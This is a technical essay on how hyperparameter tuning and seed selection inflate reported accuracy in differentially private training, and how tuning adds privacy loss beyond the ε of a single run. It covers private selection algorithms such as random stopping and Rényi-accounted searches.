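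The pattern across datasets also suggests that test-set luck isn't the only cause. Such luck should matter least on Camelyon, which has the most test images of the seven datasets (34,904), but the average fall there was about 2.3 points at ε = 1, as large as on any other dataset. The score of one method, DP-FETA, fell by 7.3 points. Hoeffding's inequality limits test-set luck to about 1 point for 50 checkpoints on that many independent images. The true limit is looser because images cut from the same tissue slide aren't independent, but unstable classifier training, or validation images that differ from the test images, seems a likelier explanation for most of DP-FETA's fall.

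The 1.33 points are therefore best treated as a rough estimate of how much this practice adds to scores, with other effects mixed in. The practice rarely changed which method ranked first. At ε = 1, the same method led on all seven datasets under both the best-test-score and the noisy-validation protocols. At ε = 10, the leader changed only on Camelyon.

These results don't directly measure the effect of tuning DP-SGD. The search covered checkpoints of the downstream classifier, which trains without privacy noise on images that are already private. Gong and colleagues kept the generators' settings, including learning rates and batch sizes, at the defaults in the published code. Searching over those settings would mean comparing noisy private runs, and the inflation could be larger or smaller.

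### Five hundred runs with the same settings

Bao and Bindschaedler measured how much private runs vary when only the random seed changes. They chose one configuration for each condition and trained it with 500 seeds. In one set of runs, they trained a mid-sized image network on CIFAR-10 from scratch. In another, they fine-tuned a large vision transformer already trained on other images. They did the same without privacy (ε = ∞).

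| CIFAR-10 training | ε | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | ∞ | 77.56% | 0.68 | 76.03–79.64% |
| From scratch | 8 | 66.56% | 0.93 | 64.13–68.61% |
| From scratch | 4 | 60.20% | 0.93 | 57.90–63.47% |
| From scratch | 1 | 42.45% | 0.81 | 40.20–45.69% |
| Fine-tuned | ∞ | 98.32% | 0.02 | 98.17–98.33% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | 98.01% | 0.05 | 97.86–98.14% |
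| Fine-tuned | 4 | 98.00% | 0.07 | 97.79–98.12% |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 97.83% | 0.09 | 97.45–98.06% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.5 | 96.15% | 0.23 | 95.39–96.61% |

The inflation depends more on whether the model was pretrained than on the privacy budget. A researcher who trained from scratch at ε = 4 and reported the best of the 500 runs would overstate the method's average accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 0.13 points for fine-tuning at ε = 8. A search of 500 runs is unlikely, but smaller searches follow the same pattern. By the normal approximation, the best of fifty equally good settings would score about 1.8 points too high when training from scratch at ε = 1, 0.5 points when fine-tuning at ε = 0.5, and 0.1 points when fine-tuning at ε = 8.

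High accuracy doesn't fully explain why fine-tuned models vary so little. Bao and Bindschaedler also trained models from scratch on MNIST, where private accuracy was 96.8–98.5%. The standard deviation was 0.20–0.28 points, several times that of the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models with comparable accuracy.

Bao and Bindschaedler's claim that runs vary more at lower privacy budgets holds for fine-tuning, where the standard deviation rises from 0.05 points at ε = 8 to 0.23 at ε = 0.5. But for training from scratch, the standard deviation is slightly lower at ε = 1 than at ε = 8 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

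Private training from scratch was also only moderately noisier than its non-private counterpart, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points against 0.68. Jordan's long non-private runs varied by 0.15 points, but they used a different network and training schedule. Bao and Bindschaedler's non-private network reached only 77.56% accuracy, far below the 93.1% that Gong and colleagues report for classifiers trained on real CIFAR-10 images. Part of the difference between 0.15 and 0.93 therefore probably comes from less complete training rather than from privacy noise.

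### How often lucky seeds look like progress

Papers usually report an average over a few runs, which looks more trustworthy than a single best score. Bao and Bindschaedler used a simulation, first published in their 2024 conference paper, to test how much averaging protects against inflated results. In the simulation, a dishonest researcher runs a "new" method ten times and reports only the best three runs, next to three ordinary runs of a baseline. Both sets came from the same 500 fine-tuning runs, so the new method was identical to the baseline and any apparent improvement was false.

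They repeated this 1,000 times at each privacy level and applied two tests. Under the error-bar test, the new method wins if its mean minus its standard deviation is higher than the baseline's mean plus the baseline's standard deviation. Under the paired t-test, it wins if the average of the three differences between paired runs is large relative to their spread (p < 0.05). The table gives the number of false improvements per 1,000 trials.

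| Test | ε = ∞ | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bars | 345 | 357 | 382 | 397 | 402 |
| Paired t-test | 141 | 153 | 174 | 186 | 191 |

Bao and Bindschaedler would expect about 50 false improvements with honestly chosen seeds. Keeping only the best three of ten runs therefore makes false improvements three to eight times as common. Error bars do little to reveal this, because the three best runs lie close together and so have a small standard deviation as well as a high mean.

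The t-test does better mainly because it is very strict with so few runs. With three pairs, the average difference has to be at least about 4.3 times its standard error to count as significant. That strictness also makes the test miss real improvements. Bao and Bindschaedler's rule of thumb is that researchers need about $16/d^2$ runs to detect a true gain of $d$ standard deviations four times out of five. A gain as large as the run-to-run standard deviation would take about 16 runs to detect, and a gain half as large would take about 64.

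Privacy affected the error-bar counts less than one might expect. The counts at ε = ∞ and ε = 8 differ by no more than chance could explain, and the count at ε = 0.5 is only 57 higher than at ε = ∞. Both tests depend on the shape of the distribution but not on the size of the noise, because doubling every deviation from the mean would double both the differences and the error bars. In the non-private fine-tuning runs, the best of 500 was only 0.01 points above the mean and the worst was 0.15 points below it, so there was little to gain from choosing the best seeds. In the private runs, the best were much further above the mean.

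The simulation also measures only how often a false improvement appears, not its size. With normally distributed scores, the best three of ten runs average about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean. In the simulated fine-tuning task, that equals 0.05 points at ε = 8 and 0.25 points at ε = 0.5. For the runs trained from scratch, the same selection would produce a false gain of about 1 point at ε = 8.

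Picking seeds is dishonest, but an honest hyperparameter search can inflate accuracy in a similar way. A researcher who tries ten equally good learning rates, each with a new seed, and reports the best few results has unintentionally selected for luck as much as one who picks seeds.

### Test-tuned against validation-tuned DP-SGD

Gu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly comparing tuning on test data with tuning on validation data, in *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature*. They studied methods that correlate the noise between training steps so that later noise partly cancels earlier noise. They held out 10% of the training data as a validation set and used it to tune their own method, plain DP-SGD and an earlier correlated-noise method, DP-BandMF. Their results for DP-BandMF differed from the published ones, which they could match only by tuning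 DP-BandMF on the test set.

This is good evidence that the choice of tuning data can noticeably change a published score, but it doesn't isolate the inflation, because holding out a tenth of the training data also leaves fewer examples to learn from, which could account for part of the difference. Gu and colleagues also compared the methods with test-set tuning, and their own method stayed ahead under both protocols.

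Fregonara and colleagues directly compared test-set tuning with validation tuning, but without private training. Test-set tuning increased reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.1–0.2 points. That figure can't be applied directly to DP-SGD, because their models varied so little from run to run. The ratio of the increase to the run-to-run standard deviation may be a better guide. It averaged about 0.5 on the two image benchmarks and 0.7 to 1.0 on the language tasks. If the ratio for images also held for DP-SGD, test-set tuning would add about 0.5 points over validation tuning on CIFAR-10 from scratch at ε = 8, and a few hundredths of a point in fine-tuning. This is only an analogy, since their runs also varied the data split and the settings tried.

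To check whether the advantage was real, Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 newly collected images. They found no difference beyond run-to-run noise between the test-tuned and validation-tuned configurations. The search benefited only partly from lucky random seeds. The seed accounted for 16–28% of the variation in accuracy that they attributed to the settings, and the learning rate accounted for 24–32%.

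Even a clean experiment of this kind with DP-SGD would miss part of the problem. Take fifty equally good settings at ε = 8, with an average accuracy of 66.6%. Most of the variation between such runs is real differences in model quality, as calculated earlier. A validation set of 5,000 images would detect much of that difference, so it too would tend to pick a lucky model. Assuming normal distributions and independent mistakes, the expected test scores are roughly:

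| How the researcher picks the reported run | Expected test score |
|---|---|
| Best test accuracy | 68.7% |
| Best validation accuracy | 67.9% |
| Winning setting, retrained with a new seed | 66.6% |

The test-tuned score is only about 0.7 points higher than the validation-tuned score, but it is 2.1 points above what someone else would get on average by using the method. The validation-tuned score is a fair estimate for that particular model, which a hospital could deploy, but it is about 1.4 points too high as an estimate for the method.

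### Inflation compared with claimed improvements

Whether inflation of this size matters depends on how large the claimed improvements are. De and colleagues' 2022 method for private image classification is a useful example. It combines tuned settings with several changes to training, including averaging the gradients of multiple altered copies of each image before clipping. Bao and Bindschaedler reran it on CIFAR-10 against ordinary DP-SGD, with the same clipping norm, batch size and number of epochs for both:

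| ε | Ordinary DP-SGD | De and colleagues' method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.68% | 77.79% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 52.75% | 56.06% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 47.00% | 48.98% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 32.19% | 32.42% | 0.2 |

Bao and Bindschaedler's overview of published results lists 81.40% for the method at ε = 8, 3.6 points above their rerun. This gap isn't a measure of inflation, because they used a different codebase, which typically changes accuracy by 1–2 points, and the overview doesn't specify the network behind the published figure. They consider the two results comparable. Comparing a paper's own validation and test accuracies wouldn't isolate inflation either if the researchers retrained the final model on the validation images before testing.

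The 6.1-point gain at ε = 8 is far too large for seed selection to explain. The gain at ε = 0.1 is small enough that seed selection could account for it. Runs of the new method at ε = 0.1 had a standard deviation of about 1 point, so running it twice and keeping the better score would add about 0.6 points on average, more than twice the measured improvement.

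## What tuning reveals about private data and what the reported ε leaves out

A hyperparameter search can reveal information about the people in a dataset even if the researcher publishes only one model. Every run uses the training records, and every comparison between models uses the evaluation records. A paper that reports only the ε of its final run leaves out the privacy loss from the other runs and the comparisons.

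### How a chosen setting can reveal who is in the data

Choosing a learning rate or clipping norm from 100 candidates reveals at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits about the data. That could still be enough to reveal whether a particular person's record is in the dataset, which takes only one bit and is what differential privacy protects.

Papernot and Steinke, in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, constructed an example of such a leak. They drew 40 points in the plane from two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1. The negative class has its centre at (7.86, −3.36) and the positive class at (6.42, −9.17). They then trained a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a straight line, to minimize

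$$\lVert w\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\max\{0,\;1-y(w\cdot x+b)\} ,$$

where $w$ and $b$ define the line, $x$ is a point and $y$ is its class, −1 or 1. The first term favours a wide margin between the classes. The second penalizes points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the line, and the setting α controls how much this penalty counts. Papernot and Steinke trained without any privacy protection at many values of α and compared the accuracy on the training points.

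Next they added eight identical outliers at (7.9, −8.0) and labelled them negative, although this point is less than two standard deviations from the centre of the positive class and more than four from the centre of the negative class. Accuracy had fallen as α increased without the outliers, but with them it peaked at around α = 8. This is probably because the outliers make up a sixth of the enlarged dataset, so penalizing mistakes heavily enough to move the line towards them raises accuracy.

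An observer who knows the other 40 points and learns that the researcher chose α = 8 can therefore infer, without seeing the model, that the outliers were in the training data. Training the final model with DP-SGD wouldn't hide the outliers, because the researcher chose α before that run began. Papernot and Steinke describe tuning without differential privacy and then training once with it as common practice.

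The example proves that settings can leak private data, but it is little evidence of how often they do. It needed eight copies of the same outlier in a tiny dataset. An algorithm that satisfies ε-differential privacy for one record guarantees only a weaker 8ε for eight, so even if α were chosen privately at ε = 1, the outliers could make some outcomes about 3,000 times as likely. One photograph among 50,000 would rarely change the best learning rate for a neural network. Ponomareva and colleagues regard such attacks as mainly theoretical and consider private training of the released model the most important safeguard.

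One record can still decide the outcome when two settings are nearly tied. Suppose model A classifies 4,000 of 5,000 private validation images correctly and model B classifies 3,999. Replacing one image that only A gets right with one that only B gets right makes B win by 4,000 to 3,999. The probability of choosing A falls from 1 to 0, which no finite ε allows. Comparing exact accuracies therefore gives the validation images no differential privacy guarantee of its own, however many there are.

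### Why losing runs still count

To calculate the total privacy loss of a search, one has to track which records each step uses. Near, Darais and colleagues (2019) built Duet, a programming language that does this automatically. It tracks privacy loss separately for each dataset and adds losses together only when a program uses the same dataset more than once.

Every base run in a hyperparameter search uses the training records. With 50 runs of 200 epochs each, DP-SGD processes each training image about 10,000 times. The researcher uses each validation image only 50 times, once per finished model, to check whether the model classifies it correctly.

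Discarding the 49 losing models doesn't cancel their privacy loss, because the released model was chosen by comparing it with them. Suppose a training run produces either a good model or a poor one. The model is poor with probability 0.5 if Alice's record is in the training data and 0.184 if it isn't. The first probability is e times the second, and the probabilities of a good model differ by a smaller factor, so one run satisfies ε = 1.

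Now suppose the researcher trains ten times and releases the best model. It is poor only if all ten runs were poor:

$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{0.184^{10}}\approx\frac{1/1{,}000}{1/22{,}500{,}000}\approx e^{10}\approx 22{,}000 .$$

In this example, releasing one model out of ten has a privacy loss of ε = 10, the same as the basic composition bound for releasing all ten. Papernot and Steinke show that this can happen for any fixed number of repetitions. The example is a worst case, and the revealing outcome is rare even when the data includes Alice's record. Private selection algorithms have much lower proven bounds on privacy loss, but a researcher who simply keeps the best run can't assume that those bounds apply.

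### What the ε of one run covers

How much the reported ε leaves out depends on which records the researcher used to choose the settings. The table assumes the final model comes from a single run at ε = 1. Any search has 50 such runs, and the researcher adds enough noise to the comparison to make the choice private at ε = 1. The totals use basic composition, and a privacy accountant would usually give smaller totals.

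| How the researcher chose the settings | Total ε for training records | Total ε for comparison records | Missing from the reported ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 1 | No comparison | Nothing |
| By accuracy on a separate private validation set | 50 | 1 | 49 runs and the comparison |
| By accuracy on the test set | 50 | 1 | 49 runs and the comparison |
| By accuracy on the training data | 51 | Same records | 49 runs and the comparison |

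If the researcher compared exact scores, as in an ordinary search, the comparison would have no finite ε to put in the table.

**Settings fixed in advance.** The ε of the single run covers all use of the training records if the settings came from public data, published defaults or another source that didn't involve those records. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that an engineer with years of experience of a dataset may start from settings that already reflect it, and that nobody could calculate the exact privacy loss from that experience. Researchers may also have used private records to compare model architectures or compute summary statistics before the first counted run. If the test records are private, publishing an exact test accuracy also reveals something about them that the training ε doesn't cover.

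When the researcher tunes on a separate validation set, the reported ε covers the use of the training records in the winning run but not in the other 49. It doesn't cover the validation records, because they never went through DP-SGD. Protecting them requires adding noise to the comparison between runs. If the researcher then retrains the winning setting on the training and validation records together, both groups are used in one more run, and the totals in the table rise to 51 for the training records and 2 for the validation records.

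**The test set.** Tuning on the test set has the same privacy accounting as tuning on a validation set, except that it exposes the test records instead. It also inflates the reported accuracy. Near and colleagues note that picking the best model on sensitive test data can't satisfy differential privacy, since the choice might reveal something about those data. Gong and colleagues give a different reason, that the test and validation sets come from the same distribution as the training data. That explanation is misleading, because differential privacy allows an algorithm to learn about a population, and a comparison that never uses the training records can't add to their privacy cost. A paper that states an ε for its training set alone may be correct about that set and still give no guarantee to the people whose records are in the test set.

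When models are compared on the **training data**, both the training runs and the comparison use those records' privacy budget. Papernot and Steinke call held-out points "fresh" from a privacy perspective, meaning that scoring a model on them uses none of the training records' budget.

Near and colleagues' tuning program, based on an earlier algorithm by Chaudhuri and Vinterbo, is an example of full accounting in this last case. With $n$ candidate learning rates, the program trains a model for each with $1/n$ of the privacy budget and scores all the models on the training data. It then privately chooses one with the exponential mechanism, a random selection that favours high scores, and retrains with the winning learning rate at the full budget. Tuning uses slightly more privacy budget than the final run, so the true total is a little over twice that of the final run alone. However, each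 candidate trains with much more noise than the final model, and the best setting at a small ε may not be the best at a larger one. Rehn and colleagues found this problem with the clipping norm.

### Why the comparison is cheap

One validation image changes each model's count of correct answers by at most one, so the Laplace noise in Gong and colleagues' validation protocol can be small. With 5,000 validation images and ε = 1, the noise has a scale of one image, or 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. If one model leads another by ten images, or 0.2 points, the noise reverses their order only about once in 7,300 comparisons.

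The same ε reduces accuracy far more when applied to training. In Bao and Bindschaedler's repeated CIFAR-10 runs from scratch, models trained at ε = 1 averaged 42% accuracy, against 78% without privacy. DP-SGD has to hide each record's influence on every parameter at every step, whereas the comparison only has to hide one vote in a count of thousands.

The noise can be this small only because the researcher keeps the scores secret. Publishing all 50 scores at a total of ε = 1 would leave ε = 0.02 for each under basic composition, and the noise scale would rise from one image to 50 images, or one percentage point.

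Some applications also need more noise. If neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record, one replacement can raise one model's count and lower another's, so the noise has to be twice as large, which is still only 0.04 points. If the guarantee covers a person who contributed 20 validation images, the noise scale is 20 images, or 0.4 points. For a hospital with only 200 validation images, one image changes accuracy by half a point.

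For a large validation set, though, almost all the privacy loss from a search comes from repeated training. In the table above, comparing the runs on a separate validation set instead of the training data reduces the total from 51 to 50. Cutting the search from 50 runs to 10 then reduces the total from 50 to 10.

### Why classifiers trained on synthetic data are different

A researcher can avoid the privacy loss from repeated training by training one private generator on the real images and then fitting classifiers to its synthetic images. The researcher can then train a hundred classifiers with different architectures, learning rates and numbers of epochs without further privacy loss, because post-processing a differentially private output doesn't weaken its guarantee. Training them directly on the real images with DP-SGD would take a hundred private runs.

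Choosing among the classifiers by their accuracy on real held-out images still exposes those images, so that comparison needs its own noise.

Tuning the generator, however, does add to the privacy loss. If a researcher tries ten clipping norms for the generator and keeps the one whose synthetic images give the best classifier, all ten private runs have used the training images.

### Choosing a random seed

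Bao and Bindschaedler reject picking a good random seed for private training because the privacy guarantee depends on noise that an attacker can't predict. In ordinary machine learning, publishing the seed helps others reproduce a result, and there is a plausible case for picking a good one. As Bao and Bindschaedler describe it, users care about the model they get, not the others that training might have produced.

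Once an attacker knows the seed, training is no longer random, and each dataset produces exactly one model. An attacker who also has the code and every other record can train once with Alice's record and once without it, and see which result matches the released model. The released model has probability 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so the stated ε does not hold, however much noise DP-SGD added.

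The guarantee for a single run doesn't hold if the researcher picked the seed for its result, even if the seed stays secret. That guarantee assumes that the noise is a fresh random draw. A researcher who tries ten secret seeds and keeps the most accurate model releases one whose noise happened to work well with these particular records. Searching over ten seeds uses at least as much of the privacy budget as searching over ten learning rates. As in Alice's example, ten runs at ε = 1 add up to ε = 10.

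If the researcher varied only the seed, she can discard the ten models and train once more with a new secret seed. The single-run ε then applies to the released model, because the first ten runs had no influence on it. After a search over learning rates, retraining with a new seed doesn't make the single-run ε valid again, because the chosen learning rate still depends on the earlier runs.

These rules conflict with good engineering practice. *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (Holohan, 2023) lists reproducibility among the requirements for a good random number generator, because engineers need it for testing and debugging. One solution is to use fixed seeds on public or artificial data and draw a new secret seed for every run on sensitive records.

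### The defence that benchmark data are public

One defence of leaving tuning out of the privacy accounting is that it harms nobody when the data are public. Papernot and Steinke call MNIST a standard non-private dataset in their ethics statement. On this view, the ε in a benchmark paper only describes how much noise one run used, and counting the search towards ε would protect no one.

The premise is reasonable for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It is harder to accept for some other benchmarks, such as CelebA, which contains faces, and Gong and colleagues avoid certain public image collections because of privacy and copyright concerns. But the main objection applies even if no one in the benchmark is harmed. To report 80% accuracy at ε = 3 is to claim that users can have both at once on sensitive data.

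A hospital can repeat the search on its patients' records, which raises its total ε above 3, or copy the published settings. If it copies them and trains once, its total ε is 3, but its model may be less accurate because the researcher tuned those settings for photographs of cats and lorries.

The second option is also the best defence of the practice. If the published settings work well on new data, the researcher only had to search once, on public images, and later users can adopt the settings without repeating the search. A paper can test this by fixing the settings on one benchmark and reporting accuracy on another that was not used for tuning. Without such a test, the reader doesn't know whether the reported accuracy and ε can be achieved together on new data.

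Ignoring the privacy loss from tuning can also distort comparisons between methods. In Bao and Bindschaedler's tests, automatic clipping scored 98.14% on MNIST, against 98.15% for ordinary clipping, and 86.72% on Fashion-MNIST, against 86.65%. The two methods look equally good if only the ε of one run is counted. But tuning ordinary clipping over five learning rates and five clipping norms takes 25 private runs, while automatic clipping takes only five because it has no clipping norm to tune. On sensitive data, the 20 extra runs could matter far more than a few hundredths of a point in accuracy.

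## Selecting the best run within the privacy budget

A researcher who wants an ε that covers a whole hyperparameter search can add up the privacy losses of all the runs, but the total grows with every run. Private selection algorithms release only the best run and choose the number of runs at random. Their worst-case ε can be as low as two or three times that of a single run, even for a long search. But the search takes more computation, the researcher can't fix its length, and each run can use only part of the privacy budget.

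### Adding up the losses

Plain composition starts from k training runs that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The researcher trains all k models, compares them on held-out data and releases the best. By basic composition, the training records lose at most (kε, kδ). A second rule, advanced composition, sometimes gives a smaller total. Talwar, in *Privacy-Computation Trade-Offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection* (2025), states it for this procedure as

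$$\Big(k\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')},\;\; k\delta+\delta'\Big)$$

for any δ′ between 0 and 1. With 50 runs at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the total falls from 5 to 4.2. With 50 runs at ε = 1, the formula gives 87, so the basic total of 50 is better.

Composition suits a researcher who wants to publish all k models, or who uses early results to decide what to try next, because the total privacy loss accounts for both. If she releases only one model, composition uses more of the privacy budget than necessary.

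### Adding noise to the comparison

The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, takes a fixed list of candidates and a score $u_i$ for each. One record may change any score by at most Δ, the score's sensitivity. The mechanism then picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$\Pr[i]\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,u_i}{2\Delta}\right).$$

Another method, report-noisy-max, adds independent random noise to every score and releases only the name of the run with the highest noisy score. Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε is always enough, and half that is enough if adding a record can never lower a score, as with counts of correctly classified images. Gong and colleagues' noisy validation protocol works this way.

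Either method uses ε of the privacy budget regardless of the number of candidates, but the error grows slowly as candidates are added. With probability 1 − β, the exponential mechanism picks one of $k$ candidates whose score is within (2Δ/ε) ln(k/β) of the best. For 50 models, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, this bound is 14 images, or 0.28 percentage points on a validation set of 5,000.

Both methods protect only the records used to compute the scores. They treat the 50 models as fixed, but changing one training record can change all 50 and might turn a run that converges into one that fails. Accuracy therefore has no useful sensitivity bound as a function of the training data, and the privacy budget for the training records must still cover all 50 runs.

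### The calculation from 2016

Abadi and colleagues accounted for their own tuning with a theorem that Gupta and colleagues had published in 2010. Its input is a private training algorithm that picks a setting at random, a validation count with sensitivity 1, and a target count Q that a random run reaches with probability at least $p$. For a privacy parameter ε′ and a failure probability β, the theorem promises an algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − β, returns a model scoring at least

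$$Q-\frac{4}{\varepsilon'}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon'\beta p}.$$

The validation records pay 8ε′.

Abadi and colleagues used a validation set of 10,000 images and a target accuracy of 95%, so Q = 9,500. With ε′ = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the shortfall is 8 ln(40/p) images. This is below 100 images, or one percentage point, if at least about one setting in 6,700 reaches the target. The search can then find a model within one percentage point of the target at ε = 4 for the validation set.

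The number is less impressive than it looks. The exponential mechanism could choose among 6,700 finished models at ε = 4 and, with 95% probability, lose at most six images. The difficulty lies in training them, and the theorem's algorithm trains far more than 6,700. It calls the training algorithm

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon'\beta p}\right)^{2}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon'\beta p}$$

times, or about 900 billion times with these values. Abadi and colleagues tried at most a hundred settings, for which the formula still requires about 130 million runs. The theorem describes a procedure that nobody could carry out with a neural network, and it doesn't cover the ordinary search they did.

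### Stopping at random

Liu and Talwar's 2019 paper, *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, removed the need for a known target and a low-sensitivity score. Their algorithm needs only a list of settings, a training algorithm that satisfies ε-differential privacy with each of them, and a way to rank the results:

1. Pick a setting at random, train once and score the model.
2. Stop with probability γ. Otherwise, go back to the first step.
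3. Release the best run, and nothing about the others.

The number of runs then follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/γ, and the whole search satisfies 3ε-differential privacy for any γ. According to Talwar, Israel's Ministry of Health used the algorithm to release data on live births in 2014.

The earlier example of Alice's record shows why a random number of runs helps. Releasing the best of exactly ten runs at ε = 1 made a poor model about $e^{10}$ times as likely with her record in the data as without it. If the search instead stops after each run with probability 0.1, it still averages ten runs, but it releases a poor model with probability 9.1% with her record and 2.2% without it. The ratio is about 4.1, or $e^{1.4}$.

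A poor model now probably means that the search stopped early, whereas before it implied ten bad runs in a row. Early stopping also makes the search less useful, because it now returns a poor model 9.1% of the time instead of 0.1% when Alice's record is in the data.

The factor of 3 comes from a short calculation. Let $x$ be the probability that one run scores below a particular model $y$, and let $K$ be the number of runs. To release $y$, one of the $K$ runs must produce it and the other $K-1$ must score lower. Ignoring ties,

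$$\Pr[\text{release }y]=\Pr[\text{one run gives }y]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[K x^{K-1}\big].$$

Changing one record alters the first factor by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the number of runs is fixed at $k$, the second factor is $kx^{k-1}$, which can change by $e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$, so the total is kε. With random stopping, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[K x^{K-1}\big]=\frac{\gamma}{\big(\gamma+(1-\gamma)(1-x)\big)^2}.$$

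$1-x$ is the probability that a run at least matches $y$, so it also changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The denominator therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$, and the total is $3\varepsilon$.

The researcher has to keep the number of runs secret. If someone knows that the search took exactly ten runs, the privacy guarantee against that person is the same as for a fixed search of ten, with a worst-case privacy loss of 10ε. Publishing a table of all the tuning runs would reveal the number, and publishing the computing time could too.

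Liu and Talwar also showed that any reasonably useful method of this kind must use about 2ε of privacy budget in the worst case, as Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025) explain in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*. This result casts doubt on the theorem Abadi and colleagues used, which counts only one run's ε against the training records' privacy budget.

The 3ε guarantee assumes δ = 0. This is its main limitation for deep learning, because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise and has no finite ε at δ = 0. Liu and Talwar also treated positive δ, but not in the form that modern privacy accountants use.

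### Rényi accounting and other ways to draw the number of runs

Papernot and Steinke, in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, adapted the method to DP-SGD. Instead of limiting the largest ratio between an outcome's probabilities on two neighbouring datasets, Rényi differential privacy limits an average of powers of that ratio. An algorithm $M$ satisfies (λ, ε)-Rényi differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$,

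$$\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim M(D)}\left[\left(\frac{\Pr[M(D)=Y]}{\Pr[M(D')=Y]}\right)^{\lambda-1}\right]\le\varepsilon .$$

A higher order λ gives more weight to rare outcomes that reveal more about the data. Privacy accountants track the loss at many orders, then convert the result to (ε, δ).

The steps of the search are the same as before, except that the researcher draws the number of runs K in advance from a truncated negative binomial distribution. This family has a shape parameter, here called $r$, and a parameter γ between 0 and 1. At $r=1$ it is the geometric distribution. At $r=0$ it is the logarithmic distribution,

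$$\Pr[K=k]=\frac{(1-\gamma)^k}{k\,\ln(1/\gamma)},\qquad k=1,2,\dots$$

Papernot and Steinke's main theorem covers a base run that satisfies (λ, ε)- and (λ̂, ε̂)-Rényi differential privacy. The complete search then satisfies (λ, ε_total)-Rényi differential privacy with

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon+(1+r)\Big(1-\frac1{\hat\lambda}\Big)\hat\varepsilon+\frac{(1+r)\ln(1/\gamma)}{\hat\lambda}+\frac{\ln \mathbb{E}[K]}{\lambda-1}.$$

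The first term is the privacy loss from the released run, and the other three are the additional loss from choosing it. The total depends on the average number of runs only through its logarithm. If the base run satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, the total simplifies to (2 + r)ε. That gives Liu and Talwar's 3ε for the geometric distribution and 2ε for the logarithmic one.

The theorem can also cover the validation records. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every count before the comparison limits their privacy loss over the whole search to (2 + r)ε.

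A second theorem covers a Poisson-distributed number of runs with mean μ. Suppose the base run also satisfies ordinary (ε̂, δ̂)-differential privacy, with $e^{\hat\varepsilon}\le 1+1/(\lambda-1)$. The total is then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon+\mu\hat\delta+\frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda-1}.$$

A Poisson count can be zero, in which case the algorithm has to return something that doesn't depend on the data.

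### Example: ten runs on average

One of Papernot and Steinke's examples has a base run with a Rényi loss of 0.1λ at every order λ, as if it added Gaussian noise once. At δ = 10⁻⁶, a single run has ε = 2.14. For a logarithmic number of runs with mean 10, ln(1/γ) is 3.61 and the theorem gives a Rényi loss of

$$0.1(\lambda-1)+\frac{\ln 10}{\lambda-1}+2\sqrt{0.1\times3.61}.$$

At λ = 12.5, which is close to the best choice, the three terms are 1.15, 0.20 and 1.20. Converting the sum to δ = 10⁻⁶ adds 0.90, so the search has a total ε of 3.45. The table lists results from the same formulas for other distributions. Its third column gives the average share of single runs that the released model beats.

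| Number of runs | Chance of at most one run | Share of single runs beaten | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | 100% | 50% | 2.14 |
| Logarithmic, mean 10 | 27% | 75% | 3.45 |
| Poisson, mean 10 | 0.05% | 90% | 3.78 |
| Geometric, mean 10 | 10% | 83% | 4.07 |
| Always ten, by composition | 0% | 91% | 7.77 |

Drawing the number of runs from a logarithmic distribution with a mean of ten gives the smallest ε, but more than a quarter of these searches train only one model. A Poisson distribution with the same mean gives a slightly larger ε and finds almost as good a model as a fixed search of ten runs, with about half the ε of the fixed search.

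Papernot and Steinke saw the same advantage when they tuned the learning rate of a small network on MNIST between 0.025 and 1, keeping the other settings fixed and repeating the search 500 times. The Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given total ε. They describe this search as relatively simple, and by their calculations the negative binomial distribution with $r=0.5$ is better if the researcher has more budget and wants a very good result.

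The method requires every base run to satisfy the same privacy bound, and the researcher must draw the settings at random from a fixed list. Narrowing the list after seeing the first results would need a different analysis. Papernot and Steinke warn that tuning may double or triple the privacy parameter, which is more than some projects can accept. In that case, they suggest reporting two guarantees, one for the base run and one for the whole search.

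### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

Tripling ε may seem a lot for releasing one model. Xiang, Wang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, asked whether tuning really leaks that much. For private algorithms in general, it can. They constructed a base algorithm with ε = 1 and three possible outputs, A, B and C, where C scores highest and A lowest. Its output probabilities depend only on whether the number of records is even or odd:

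| Output | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89.7% | 72.7% |
| B | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| C | 10.0% | 27.2% |

A geometric search with an average of 1,000 runs nearly always releases C. It releases B with probability 0.026% if the number of records is even and 0.0013% if it is odd. An even number makes each run more likely to produce B and less likely to produce C, which would beat B. Together these effects give ε = 2.96, just under the theoretical limit of 3.

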